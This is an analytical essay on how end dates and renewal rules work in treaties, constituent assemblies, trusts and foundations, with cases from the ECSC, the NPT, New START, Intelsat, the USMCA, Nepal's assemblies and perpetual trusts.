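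The European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) treaty expired on schedule on July 23, 2002, but by then little of the organization was still separate. In 1958 its six founding members had set up the European Economic Community, which had no end date and covered nearly the whole economy. In 1967 they merged the ECSC's executive, the High Authority, into the European Commission and combined the staff of both communities, so few jobs depended on the 2002 date. According to CORDIS, the EU's research news service, the only ECSC institution left was a consultative committee of producers, workers and consumers. Its work went to the Economic and Social Committee, according to CVCE's *The expiry of the ECSC Treaty in 2002*.

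The members had also gradually moved coal and steel under the general European treaty before the deadline, according to CVCE. State aid to steel companies came under the same rules as aid to other industries (CORDIS, *State aid to steel R&D subject to new rules*). Ministers passed a separate regulation that kept one small duty in force after the treaty expired, requiring steel companies to continue sending the Commission statistics until the end of December (Agence Europe, *Commission ready for post-ECSC*, 2002).

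The Community's money was harder to transfer. It had net assets of about €1.6 billion from its tax on coal and steel companies. Governments agreed to spend the income from these assets on research for the two industries, but a British minister told Parliament in 2000 that the existing European treaty provided no legal basis for the transfer (Hansard (2000)). They added a protocol to the Treaty of Nice to provide that basis. The treaty took effect only in February 2003, six months after the Community expired, so the governments adopted a separate decision that let the Commission manage the assets from July 24, 2002 (European Parliament's *Expiry of the ECSC treaty*).

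The Commission was still winding up old loans years later. By then, low interest rates had left the fund with too little income to sustain the research program, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Winding-up of the European Coal and Steel Community nearly completed as planned*.

The European Coal and Steel Community dissolved, but the European Community absorbed most of its work. Expiry ended only some of its special powers, such as the tax on producers and the crisis quotas. The Commission had last used those quotas for steel in the 1980s. The members could let the treaty lapse calmly because they had spent decades building a substitute that most of them preferred.

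### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty lost its end date

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into five states with nuclear weapons and all the others, which promise never to acquire them. In return, the others get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The American and Soviet drafts of the 1960s had no end date. Italy and West Germany, among others, did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever before they knew how the treaty would affect their security and their nuclear industries.

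The compromise, in Article X, required a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect. A majority of the parties would decide whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods", but they could not choose to end it immediately. The majority's decision would bind all parties, so no single state could end the treaty by refusing to renew it.

The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. The nuclear states and their allies wanted indefinite extension. A group that included Indonesia, Iran and Malaysia proposed rolling periods of 25 years, to keep pressure on the nuclear states to disarm. Canada collected signatures for indefinite extension from more than 100 of the 178 parties, well above the 90 it needed.

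A vote would still have put dozens of states on record against the decision, and delegates could not agree on whether the ballot should be secret. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, instead negotiated a package that opponents could tolerate. On May 11 the conference adopted, without a vote, a text stating that a majority existed for indefinite extension and that the treaty would therefore continue indefinitely.

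The rest of the package contained what the non-nuclear states received:

- a stronger review process, with conferences every five years and preparatory meetings before each one
- a list of principles that called for a treaty banning nuclear tests by the end of 1996, a ban on producing material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals
- a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, which Arab states demanded because Israel had not joined the treaty

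The UN adopted the nuclear test ban treaty in September 1996, but it has never taken effect because several countries whose ratification it needs, including the United States, have not ratified it. Governments have not negotiated the ban on producing fissile material for weapons, and the Middle East has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences in 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without agreement on a substantive final document.

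The non-nuclear states probably gave up less leverage than critics suggest when they agreed in 1995 to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Critics conclude that these states traded their leverage for promises they could not enforce, and rolling terms would have given them another decision to bargain over in 2020. But most of them wanted the treaty because it kept their neighbors from building nuclear weapons, so a threat to let it end would have been hard to believe. Each also kept the right to withdraw on three months' notice, which North Korea invoked in 2003.

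As a middle course, the conference could have extended the treaty for a fixed period and made the next extension depend on specific steps, such as bringing the test ban into force. That would have tested the nuclear states' promises but put the treaty itself at some risk, and in 1995 most members thought the risk too high.

### Nuclear limits since New START expired

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side's deployed strategic warheads, as the treaty counted them, at 1,550. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed a single extension of up to five years, which Presidents Biden and Putin used in 2021. The US Senate did not have to vote again because it had already approved the extension clause. A second extension would have required a new agreement.

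New START had weakened before its end date. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation while promising to respect the treaty's caps. In September 2025 he offered to keep to them for a year after expiry if the United States did the same. President Trump declined, according to Internazionale's *Russia says it won’t breach limits of expired nuclear treaty* (2026). The treaty lapsed on February 5, 2026, and Trump called that day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

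Since New START expired, no binding limit has applied to US and Russian strategic arsenals, for the first time in more than half a century. Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament on February 11 that Russia would observe the old caps as long as the United States did not exceed them (Defense News, *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says*, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) also mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked, a period that ended in August.

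Informal restraint of this kind is hard to verify, because neither side now inspects the other's missiles or receives the treaty's regular data. It is also easy to abandon. According to a February headline in Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News* (2026), the US Air Force is ready to put multiple warheads on its land-based missiles if directed.

Trump wants any new treaty to include China, which has far fewer warheads and has long resisted joining. On November 19, 2026, he met Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the three announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). By December there were still no negotiations on a successor treaty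 (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026).

The expiry of START I had gone better. The treaty, signed in 1991, lapsed in December 2009 before its replacement was ready, but the two governments said they would keep working in its spirit and signed New START four months later. When New START expired in 2026, one of them did not want a similar successor. New START also limited what governments could do, so its end gave them more freedom, and an end date on a treaty of this kind favors whichever side wants to escape the limits.

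### Why the United States gave up control of Intelsat

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements that its members expected to replace. Some researchers now propose it as a model for an international AI project. In 1964 only the United States and the Soviet Union could launch satellites. Comsat, an American company that Congress had created two years earlier, held 61 percent of Intelsat's investment and votes and managed the system. Its share would shrink as more countries joined, but the agreements kept it above 50 percent.

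European governments accepted this because it was temporary. The agreements required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, with the aim of having them in force a year later, but they set no date for the interim rules to lapse. If talks failed, Comsat would keep its majority, and the United States held enough of the investment to block any replacement.

The talks opened in Washington in February 1969 and lasted more than two years. The definitive agreements took effect on February 12, 1973, three years after the target. They tied each member's investment to its use of the system and barred any member from casting more than 40 percent of the votes on the board, where important decisions usually needed two thirds. Comsat stayed as manager under a six-year contract, and then an international staff took over. By the 1980s, Comsat's share was around a quarter.

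The United States had accepted the loss of its majority for practical reasons. A satellite link needs a ground station at each end, so a global network was worth little without foreign partners. Members could also build regional systems, and France and West Germany were already developing a satellite. The United States preferred having less control over a single network to controlling a smaller one. American companies also still led in building satellites and could expect to win most of the contracts.

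The interim label helped by making a second negotiation legitimate. Without it, the Europeans might have refused to join in 1964, or might later have had to ask the United States to reopen a permanent bargain. But the label did not determine the outcome, since the default favored the United States throughout. If Comsat had been able to run a global system alone, the interim arrangement might well have lasted much longer.

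### The review clause in the North American trade agreement

The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) replaced an earlier trade agreement, NAFTA, in July 2020. During the negotiations, the first Trump administration proposed that it expire after five years unless renewed. Canada and Mexico objected that this would discourage investment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026), and the three countries settled on a 16-year term with a joint review after six years.

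Under Article 34.7, reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *Final Provisions* (2023), a new 16-year term begins automatically if all three heads of government confirm in writing at the review that they want one. The next review then comes within six years. If any of them does not confirm, the countries must review the agreement every year until all three agree to extend it or it expires in 2036. They can also confirm an extension at any time between reviews.

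The United States wanted the clause to give it leverage. In December 2025, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, quoting his predecessor, Robert Lighthizer, told Congress that the clause ensured the United States would never again have "permanently given away its economic leverage" (Greer (2025), *Opening Statement for House Ways and Means and Senate Finance Committees*). Greer listed demands on matters including Canadian dairy rules and Mexican energy policy, and said he would recommend renewal only if the countries resolved such issues. By then Mexico had changed some of its intellectual property and customs rules.

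At the USMCA's joint review on July 1, 2026, Canada and Mexico supported renewal and the United States refused to renew the agreement "in its current form" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026)). All the agreement's rights and duties still apply (White & Case, *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026)). By late September the three countries had not announced a date for the first annual review. The United States was negotiating with Mexico but had not announced formal talks with Canada, and in August it had imposed 50 percent tariffs on some Canadian goods. In mid-November Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, described his country's talks with Washington as "two steps forward, one step back" (Percival, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (2026)).

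Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) judges the first review a procedural success but a missed opportunity to update the agreement, because the talks spread to tariffs, migration, drugs and border security. It recommends keeping such disputes out of future reviews. That may be unrealistic, since a government that wants leverage has an incentive to raise them.

The 2036 expiry date adds little to the American threat, because any party can already withdraw on six months' notice, which would do harm far sooner. The clause mainly creates regular occasions for bargaining, at which a government loses almost nothing by refusing to extend the agreement. The agreement stays in force, and the government can change its mind at any time. Much of the burden falls on companies deciding where to build a factory, because a plant that opens in 2029 may operate for decades after 2036.

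### When an end date ends a treaty and when it reopens the bargain

An expiry date can help the country that gains less from a treaty. Suppose a treaty is worth $10 billion a year to one country and $4 billion to another, compared with having no treaty. If the treaty is permanent, neither can easily change its terms. If it is about to lapse, the second country can ask for more because it has less to lose. They might renew the treaty on new terms that split the total gain of $14 billion equally, which would raise the second country's share from $4 billion to $7 billion.

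An end date therefore tends to lead to renegotiation when every party still gains from the treaty and at least one thinks it could gain more. The treaty is likely to end when the parties have a substitute, as with the European Coal and Steel Community, or when one of them prefers no treaty to any terms the others will offer. It can also end by accident if each side holds out too long, or if one side demands something for renewal that the other cannot deliver. Russia, for example, could not bring China into a nuclear treaty.

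Majority renewal suits a treaty whose collapse would be dangerous, because a single holdout cannot end it, though the minority loses its chance to demand better terms. Unanimous renewal is better for a treaty that grants a power its members fear, since any one of them can end that power by refusing to renew.

The rule for the period after the end date matters just as much. For a restraint such as a cap on warheads, the parties can agree in advance that the limits and inspections will continue for two years while they negotiate. For an interim body that one member dominates, the default should leave that member worse off the longer the talks take. Intelsat's founders could have cut Comsat's votes by five percentage points for each year after January 1970 that the permanent agreements were late. Comsat would have lost its majority by 1973 even if the talks had failed.

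## Ending an assembly that writes the rules

Comsat could not have escaped a rule that shrank its votes, because it could not rewrite the Intelsat agreements alone. A constituent assembly, which writes a constitution, may be able to change the law that set its end date, often with no higher body to stop it. The political theorist Jon Elster observes in *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making* that these assemblies believe themselves omnipotent once they exist.

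Under the theory of constituent power, an assembly that creates a constitution acts for the people, so the old legal order cannot bind it. In *Is it time to abandon the theory of constituent power?*, Verdugo (2023) sets out objections to the theory but acknowledges that it remains mainstream in many countries.

Assemblies also have a practical reason to ignore instructions from the people who convened them, and an end date is one such instruction. Elster's *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995) points out that a country usually calls an assembly because the existing regime has failed, so the members see little reason to take instructions from it. In 1787 Congress asked the Philadelphia convention only to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation. The delegates wrote a new constitution, sent it to special state conventions instead of the state legislatures,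 and required the approval of nine states instead of all 13.

| Assembly | What was meant to end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| England's Long Parliament, 1640 | After 1641, only an act of Parliament | Expelled in 1653, recalled, dissolved itself in 1660 |
| Philadelphia convention, 1787 | Finishing its proposal | Left after four months |
| French National Constituent Assembly, 1789 | Finishing the constitution | Left in 1791, with its members barred from the next legislature |
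| French Convention, 1792 | Finishing the constitution | Left in 1795, with two thirds of the next legislature reserved for its members |
| Russia, 1918 | Nothing fixed | Closed by the government after one sitting |
| India, 1946 | Finishing the constitution | Became the provisional parliament until 1952 |
| Pakistan, 1947 | Nothing fixed | Dissolved by the governor-general in 1954 |
| Nepal's first assembly, 2008 | A two-year term | Extended four times, expired in 2012 without a constitution |
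| Nepal's second assembly, 2013 | A date in the constitution it wrote | Finished in 2015, sat as parliament until 2017 |
| Venezuela, 2017 | A two-year term it set itself | Extended to the end of 2020, closed without a constitution |

### A Parliament that no one else could dissolve

In 1641 Charles I needed money for his army in the north of England after a war with the Scots. The Commons could not raise it without credit, and lenders feared that the king, who could normally dissolve Parliament whenever he liked, would do so before it had arranged to repay them. That May he accepted the *Parliament Act 1640*, named for the year the session began, under which only an act of Parliament could dissolve the Parliament then sitting. Its preamble cites the difficulty of getting credit while people feared an early dissolution.

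The act was a credible commitment to the lenders, but it had no end date. If the act had ended the protection once Parliament had provided for the loans, the king would have recovered his power to call an election. Instead, the members kept their seats through a civil war. In December 1648 the army expelled those who wanted to negotiate with Charles, and the remaining members, known as the Rump, had him tried and executed.

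The Rump debated new elections for years without holding them. On April 20, 1653, Oliver Cromwell, who commanded the army, used soldiers to clear the chamber. Historians disagree about whether the election bill under debate that day would have let the sitting members keep their seats. The army recalled the Rump in 1659, and in February 1660 General George Monck brought back the members expelled in 1648, on the understanding that they would call an election. They voted to dissolve Parliament on March 16.

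Even then the legal position was doubtful, because a valid act needed a king's assent and there had been no king on the throne for 11 years. The next Parliament passed an act, with Charles II's assent, declaring the old one dissolved. The 1641 rule had blocked every lawful way of removing the members against their will, so only soldiers could do it.

### Barring drafters from the next legislature

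The Philadelphia delegates had little reason to prolong the convention. They could not pass laws or raise taxes, and Congress was still governing from New York. But they could stand for the offices they were creating. Benjamin Franklin proposed that senators receive no salary, because several delegates would probably become senators and people might accuse them of having "carved out places" for themselves. Elster recounts that the motion lost by six states to five.

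The French National Constituent Assembly went much further when it voted unanimously on May 16, 1791, for a motion by Maximilien Robespierre that barred its members from the first ordinary legislature. Elster quotes a biographer's remark that some deputies were "drunk with disinterestedness", but suspects many were afraid of looking selfish. The assembly finished its constitution and disbanded that September.

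Critics thought the ban wasted two years of experience. None of the 745 members of the new Legislative Assembly had sat in the body that wrote the constitution they had to operate. The Assembly declared war on Austria in April 1792, and the monarchy fell in August, ending the constitution after less than a year. Inexperience may have contributed, but many of the new deputies had run local governments. The king had also tried to flee the country in June 1791, a month after the vote on the ban, which would have damaged a constitutional monarchy under any legislature.

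The next French assembly to finish its work used this criticism to keep its members in power. In August 1795 the Convention, which had governed through the Terror, decreed that 500 of the new legislature's 750 members had to come from its own ranks. Pierre-Charles-Louis Baudin, who presented the plan, argued that the retirement of 1791 had shown how an entirely new legislature would overthrow an untested constitution. The members also had reason to fear a free election, since royalists were likely to do well and many of the members had voted to execute Louis XVI.

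Voters approved the constitution by about a million to 50,000, but the two-thirds decree by only about 205,000 to 108,000. In October, troops under Napoleon Bonaparte and other officers put down an armed revolt in Paris against the decree. The decree only delayed the voters' judgment. When a third of the seats came up for election in 1797, voters re-elected barely a dozen of the more than 200 Convention members whose terms were ending. The government then used the army to annul many of the results.

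A milder ban could keep some of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. Thailand, for example, has barred constitution drafters from running for parliament for two years. But any ban gives members a reason to stay in the assembly, since leaving it means giving up office. The deputies accepted the ban in 1791, when their work was nearly done. If they had faced it from the start, with no fixed end date, some might have written more slowly.

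Czech politicians tried the opposite approach in 1992, when Czechoslovakia was breaking up. The federal parliament had to vote to abolish the federation, and itself along with it. As Elster reports, many people believed the Czech republic's own parliament put a senate into its new constitution to offer the Czech federal deputies new seats. The deputies voted for abolition, but the Czech parliament did not give them the seats, and three years later there had still been no senate elections. A body that agrees to dissolve in return for later posts cannot enforce the bargain once it is gone.

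### Assemblies closed by a stronger power

Russians elected a constituent assembly in November 1917, just after the Bolsheviks seized power, and gave the Bolsheviks about a quarter of the vote. The assembly met in Petrograd on January 18, 1918, and refused to endorse the new government's program. Early the next morning the guards told the chairman to end the sitting because they were tired, and the government then dissolved the assembly. No wording in its mandate could have saved it, because its opponents controlled the troops.

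The lack of an end date was decisive in Pakistan. The British law that created the country in 1947 set no term for its constituent assembly and gave no one an express power to dissolve it. The assembly also served as the legislature, and after seven years it still had not adopted a constitution. By the fall of 1954 it had nearly finished a draft and had just taken away the power of the governor-general, Ghulam Mohammad, to dismiss ministers at will. On October 24 he declared that the assembly had lost the people's confidence, and the police kept its members out.

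The assembly's president, Tamizuddin Khan, sued and won in a provincial court. In March 1955 the Federal Court reversed that decision. It held that the assembly's laws had always needed the governor-general's assent, including the one that allowed Khan to sue. That reasoning cast doubt on dozens of other laws passed without his assent. In a second ruling that May, the court let the governor-general keep those laws in force temporarily on grounds of necessity, but told him to convene a new assembly. It also accepted that he could dissolve the old one, partly because it had failed at its task for so long and could otherwise have gone on forever.

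Oxford Faculty of Law's *Mara Malagodi on 'Constituent Assembly Failure in Pakistan and Nepal'* reports the view of Malagodi, a scholar of South Asian constitutions, that the courts in both countries did little more than rubber-stamp political decisions. This seems right about the outcome in Pakistan, though a fixed term would have taken away one of the governor-general's better arguments. Pakistan's second assembly finished a constitution in 1956, which the president and the army abolished two years later.

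Venezuela's constituent assembly closed peacefully because its sponsors no longer needed it. President Nicolás Maduro called it in 2017, after the opposition had won control of the National Assembly, and the opposition boycotted the election of its members. Within weeks the new body took over the power to make laws. It gave itself two years, then extended its term to December 31, 2020. That month Maduro's party won the National Assembly in another election that most of the opposition boycotted, and the constituent assembly closed on schedule without ever publishing a draft constitution. The expiry did not bind in any useful sense, because Maduro's party could continue making laws through the National Assembly.

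### Nepal's two-year assembly

Nepal's ten-year civil war ended in 2006 with an agreement to elect a constituent assembly. Article 64 of the interim constitution gave the assembly two years from its first meeting, on May 28, 2008. The assembly also served as parliament, so its members could amend Article 64. Near midnight on the last day, 580 of the 585 members present voted to extend their term by a year, according to The Asia Foundation's *Nepal Averts Constitutional Crisis* (2010).

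| Vote or proposal | Added time | What the Supreme Court did |
|---|---|---|
| May 28, 2010 | One year | Accepted it in November 2010, then rejected that reasoning in May 2011 |
| May 2011 | Three months | Upheld it in August, citing necessity |
| August 29, 2011 | Three months | Let it stand in November, but allowed only one more extension |
| November 29, 2011 | Six months | Had declared in advance that it would be the last |
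| May 2012 | Three months, proposed | Ordered the government not to proceed |

At first the court was an unreliable check on the assembly. In November 2010 three judges held that the assembly could extend its term until it had promulgated a constitution, which would have effectively removed the two-year limit. A larger bench overruled them on May 25, 2011 (Adhikari, *Final Hearing*, 2011). Three days later the assembly extended its term anyway. In August the court let that extension stand because the drafters had made some progress (Republica, *SC okays CA term extension*, 2011).

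In the Supreme Court of Nepal's *Bharatmani Jungam V. Office of the President*, in November 2011, the judges complained that politicians had treated earlier dismissals of lawsuits as approval and had ignored the reasoning. The limit in Article 64, they wrote, "must not be taken as a formality or a show". Necessity could excuse a delay beyond the assembly's control, but not one caused by its own inaction. The judges still allowed one last extension, partly because of the money the state had spent and the work already done. The assembly's term would end automatically after six months, according to Republica's *CA to automatically expire in 6 months*.

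In May 2012 Nepal's government introduced a bill to extend the assembly's term by three months, but Chief Justice Khil Raj Regmi ordered the government to stop, as Nepali Times' *No extension* reported. The assembly expired at midnight on May 27 without producing a constitution. It had lasted four years, twice its original term.

The interim constitution did not provide for a second assembly. *On the Constitutional Crisis of Nepal and the “Power to Remove Difficulties”* (Kari, 2015) calls the assembly a single-use mechanism. Because the assembly had also been the parliament, nobody could now pass an amendment to allow new elections. According to *Constitutionalism in Nepal* (Malagodi, 2013), the government announced a vote for November 2012, then one for June 2013, and held neither.

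In March 2013 President Ram Baran Yadav used a reserve power to "remove difficulties" in applying the constitution. King Gyanendra had used an earlier version of this power to appoint himself head of government in 2005. Yadav's order needed a cabinet recommendation and parliament's approval within a month, but he acted on an agreement among four party leaders, and there was no parliament to approve the order. It filled the vacuum left by the assembly's end by making Regmi, the judge who had enforced the end date, head of an interim government, although the constitution barred judges from other posts.

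Regmi's government held the election in November 2013 and then gave up power. The second assembly adopted a constitution on September 20, 2015. Under *Article 296* (Nepal Laws), the assembly then became an ordinary parliament with a term ending in January 2018, or earlier if an election came first. It held its last meeting in October 2017 (Ghimire 2017, *CA-turned-Parliament completes term*).

### Whether Nepal's end date helped

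The drafting record gives some support to deadlines. In September 2010 a committee listed 210 unsettled questions. Party leaders resolved 132 that fall. A smaller group settled 53 of the remaining 78 in the three months before the May 2011 deadline and three more during the next extension, leaving 22. A separate set of 78 questions, about dividing the country into federal states, had fallen to 25 by the time the assembly answered the last lawsuit, leaving 47 unsettled in all.

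The number of questions settled overstated the progress, because the hardest were left until last. The parties still disagreed about how many states there should be, what to call them and where to draw the borders. The Maoists, the Madhesi parties of the southern plains and many members from indigenous groups wanted states that recognized ethnic identity. The Nepali Congress and the UML, another established party, were skeptical.

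International Crisis Group's *Nepal's Constitution (I)* (2012) blames party leaders for making secretive deals and mixing constitutional questions with bargaining over government posts. It also says that any constitution adopted on May 27, 2012 could have set off violent protests. If so, three more months would probably have changed little.

Elster recommends a time limit so that no group can win by delaying. In Nepal the limit could have had the opposite effect, because if the assembly expired, voters would elect a new one. Suppose a party can get four of its ten demands in the current assembly and expects to get six after a new election. Even if it values later gains at only 80 percent as much, waiting is worth 4.8 demands rather than four, so it does better by letting the assembly expire. The Congress and the UML did gain from the election, becoming the two largest parties in the second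 assembly (ConstitutionNet 2019). That does not prove they planned it, but a deadline cannot discourage delay by parties that expect to do better afterward.

A deadline did not make the second assembly finish either. It missed its own deadline of January 2015. Earthquakes in April and May then killed about 9,000 people, and the parties completed the constitution in just over three months. Many commentators credit the disaster, a claim Hutt examines in *Before the dust settled*. The new balance of seats surely mattered too, since close to 90 percent of the assembly approved the text, according to International Crisis Group's *Nepal’s divisive new constitution* (2016).

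The end date therefore probably helped Nepal get a constitution, but only by forcing an election that weakened one side, which lost out as a result. The constitution passed amid deadly protests in the south, and International Crisis Group found that it had deepened ethnic and political divisions. International IDEA's *Nepal's Constitution Building Process* says the second assembly largely endorsed the first one's work, but critics quoted by Legally India say it overwrote the first assembly's more progressive drafts. Both could be right if the second assembly kept the parts that everyone had agreed on and changed those that mattered most to minorities.

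### Separating constitution-writing from lawmaking

Elster argues that a constituent assembly should not also serve as the legislature. Members who do both jobs have less time for the constitution, as the French deputies of 1789 found when daily business kept interrupting them. Such members also have an interest in writing a large role for parliament into the constitution, since they can then occupy it. Parliaments wrote the constitutions in Eastern Europe after 1989, and Elster found that most gave themselves wide powers to amend the text and kept presidents weak. Contrary to his theory, most also created strong constitutional courts.

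In *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount tested the second argument on a much larger sample. They classified 411 constitutions by who wrote them and scored each on 21 possible powers of the legislature. If legislators favor their own institution, the constitutions they write should score higher than those written by special assemblies. The legislators' constitutions scored slightly lower, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Only constitutions written mainly by the executive clearly gave legislatures less power.

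This weakens Elster's claim without refuting it. Members of a special assembly may expect to win seats in the next parliament, which gives them the same incentive. The study also put special assemblies that later became parliaments in the same group as ordinary legislatures. It measured the institution's powers, so it cannot show whether members tried to stay in office longer.

India is a useful test because its assembly succeeded at both writing the constitution and legislating. It first met in December 1946 and served as the legislature from independence in August 1947. It held separate sittings for the two roles, under different presiding officers. It adopted the constitution in November 1949, just under three years after it first met, and then served as the provisional parliament until the first general election.

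Pakistan and Nepal also combined the roles, and Malagodi blames this for much of their delay. India's experience shows that combining them can work, at least where one party dominates. The Congress party held a large majority in the assembly and won the 1951–52 election easily, so it had little to gain from delaying or to fear from leaving. Nepal's parties had to form coalitions, so they could use any constitutional question as a bargaining chip.

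India's experience better supports Elster's worry about amendment powers. The constitution let Parliament amend most provisions without a referendum, and the provisional parliament used that power in June 1951, before voters had elected any members directly. It allowed broader limits on free speech and protected land reform from legal challenge. The Supreme Court upheld its right to do so.

Partlett's *The Elite Threat to Constitutional Transitions* challenges the usual preference for special assemblies over ordinary legislatures. One reason for doubt is that Maduro used a special assembly to push aside Venezuela's elected parliament. Separating the assembly from the legislature protects against this only if the assembly cannot pass ordinary laws or dismiss other officials, and if courts or soldiers will enforce those limits.

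### Writing the assembly's mandate

A two-year term is generous by historical standards. In a random sample of 148 constitutions, Ginsburg and colleagues found that the constitution-making process took 1.3 years on average and that half took ten months or less. Countries recovering from civil war may need longer, but they should get that time through a long first term or a single extension that the assembly cannot grant itself. Nepal's assembly could vote itself more time, and the court did not set a final limit until a year and a half after the first extension.

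If the assembly must also serve as parliament, its two roles need separate end dates. Nepal could have ended the drafting in May 2012 and let the members pass budgets and election laws until a successor took office. The mandate should set the date of the successor's election and bar the members from postponing it.

The default rule should make delay unattractive to every side. South Africa's interim constitution gave the drafters two years to adopt a final constitution by a two-thirds majority. If a draft had only a simple majority, a panel of experts would try to amend it, and if that failed, voters could approve the draft by 60 percent in a referendum. If voters rejected it, the president had to call an election, and the new assembly could adopt a constitution with a 60 percent majority. A minority that blocked one draft therefore risked having less power to block the next. The drafters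 met the deadline with a day or two to spare.

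## Limiting the life of private power: foundations, trusts and founders' shares

A constituent assembly can often rewrite the law that limits it, but a private owner usually cannot, because courts enforce property and company law whether or not the owner agrees. American owners can instead avoid a limit by choosing which state's law governs their trust or company, and states compete for the business.

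### The rule against perpetuities

English judges developed the rule against perpetuities in the seventeenth century, when landowning families were trying to tie up their estates for generations. It applies to gifts that depend on a future event, such as a child reaching a certain age. Such a gift is void unless it is certain from the start to either take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when it was made. Lawyers call this period "lives in being plus 21 years".

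Suppose Anna dies and leaves a fund in trust for her son Ben and, after his death, for the first of his children to reach 21. Ben is alive when Anna's will takes effect, so the 21 years can run from his death. Any child of his will turn 21 within that time (the rule makes an allowance for pregnancy), so the gift is valid.

Suppose the will says 25 and none of Ben's children is that old yet. Ben could have another child after Anna's death, and everyone who was alive when she died could be dead by the time that child is two. The child would then turn 25 two years too late. Under the traditional rule, this remote possibility makes the gift to the children void from the start. Many states later softened the rule by waiting to see what happens, or by allowing a flat 90 years.

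The rule against perpetuities limits how long ownership can stay uncertain, not how long a trust can last, but in practice it ended most family trusts within about a century. A donor who wanted the maximum could name a dozen healthy babies in the will and have the trust run until 21 years after the last of them died. If that person lived to 95, the trust would last 116 years.

### How states competed to abolish it

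Only three states had abolished the rule against perpetuities before 1986, according to *Perpetuities, Taxes, and Asset Protection* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach, 2008). That year Congress introduced a new version of a federal tax on gifts that skip a generation, such as those from a grandparent to a grandchild. Each donor could exempt a set amount, at first $1 million, and money in an exempt trust escapes the tax for as long as the trust lasts. Congress set no time limit on the exemption, so state law determined how long it could last.

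The exemption is worth more the longer the trust lasts. If $1 million grows at 5 percent a year above inflation for a century, it becomes about $131 million. If the family instead pays a 40 percent tax three times during that time, about $28 million is left.

Lawyers and bankers lobbied state legislatures to allow perpetual trusts, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. By 2006, 21 states had abolished the rule against perpetuities, and The Nation's *How the Rich Can Keep Their Homes, Businesses, Artwork, and Wealth Tax-Free* reports that 28 allow perpetual or nearly perpetual trusts. Nevada's constitution forbids perpetuities, and voters rejected a proposal to remove the ban in 2002, but three years later the legislature allowed trusts to last 365 years.

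Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, used banks' reports to federal regulators to estimate how much money followed these laws. Through 2003, a state that abolished the rule gained about $6 billion in trust assets, or 20 percent, on average, and its average account grew by $200,000, according to the abstract that Lindgren posted online. The total across all the states that had abolished it was roughly $100 billion. The true figure was probably higher, because the reports left out trustees that federal bank regulators do not supervise, and it must be much higher now.

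Trust money moved between states more because of tax than because people wanted to control their property after death. *Perpetuities or Taxes?* (2006) found that abolishing the rule against perpetuities brought a state no extra trust business before the 1986 generation-skipping transfer tax. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach also report that states gained nothing from abolition if they taxed the income of trusts from elsewhere. A state therefore had to give up its most obvious source of revenue from these trusts to attract them, and the benefit went mainly to its banks and lawyers. Kraning, in *Trust the Process*, attributes South Dakota's lead in the business to inventive legislation and a well-developed trust industry.

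These trusts have not yet outlived the old limit. Even under the traditional rule, a trust created in 1995 could have lasted until late this century, so most of the extra control the change gives dead donors is still to come. Congress could remove the main incentive by ending the tax exemption after a fixed period. The Obama administration repeatedly proposed a limit of 90 years, but Congress never passed it. A federal limit would work better than action by any one state because donors could not avoid it by choosing another state.

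### Foundations that choose to close

Charities are exempt from the rule against perpetuities, so a charitable foundation can last forever unless its donor or trustees decide otherwise. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, chose to limit the life of his fund, which helped build thousands of schools for Black children in the American South. The Jewish Daily Bulletin reported that he asked his trustees to give away all the fund's money, more than $20 million, within 25 years of his death, because nobody could predict what later generations would need.

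Rosenwald also distrusted trustees. In a letter to his board, which Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Crusade* reproduces, he wrote that those in charge of large funds want to preserve the principal and often to add to it. He thought that organizations that prolong their lives indefinitely almost always become bureaucratic. His death in January 1932 gave the trustees until 1957 to close the fund, and they closed it in 1948.

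Few of Rosenwald's contemporaries followed his example, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund a Precursor of the Gates Foundation*. One later donor who did was the American industrialist John M. Olin, who wanted the money spent by trustees who had known him (Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Timeless Legacy of Donor Intent*). His foundation closed in 2005, 23 years after his death. Olin wanted to keep later trustees from changing his purposes, almost the opposite of Rosenwald's wish to leave later generations free.

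The Atlantic Philanthropies was much larger. Chuck Feeney, a founder of the Duty Free Shoppers chain, set it up in 1982. In 2002 its trustees decided to limit its life. It made its last grant commitments at the end of 2016 and closed in 2020, after giving away more than $8 billion (The Atlantic Philanthropies' *Our Story*).

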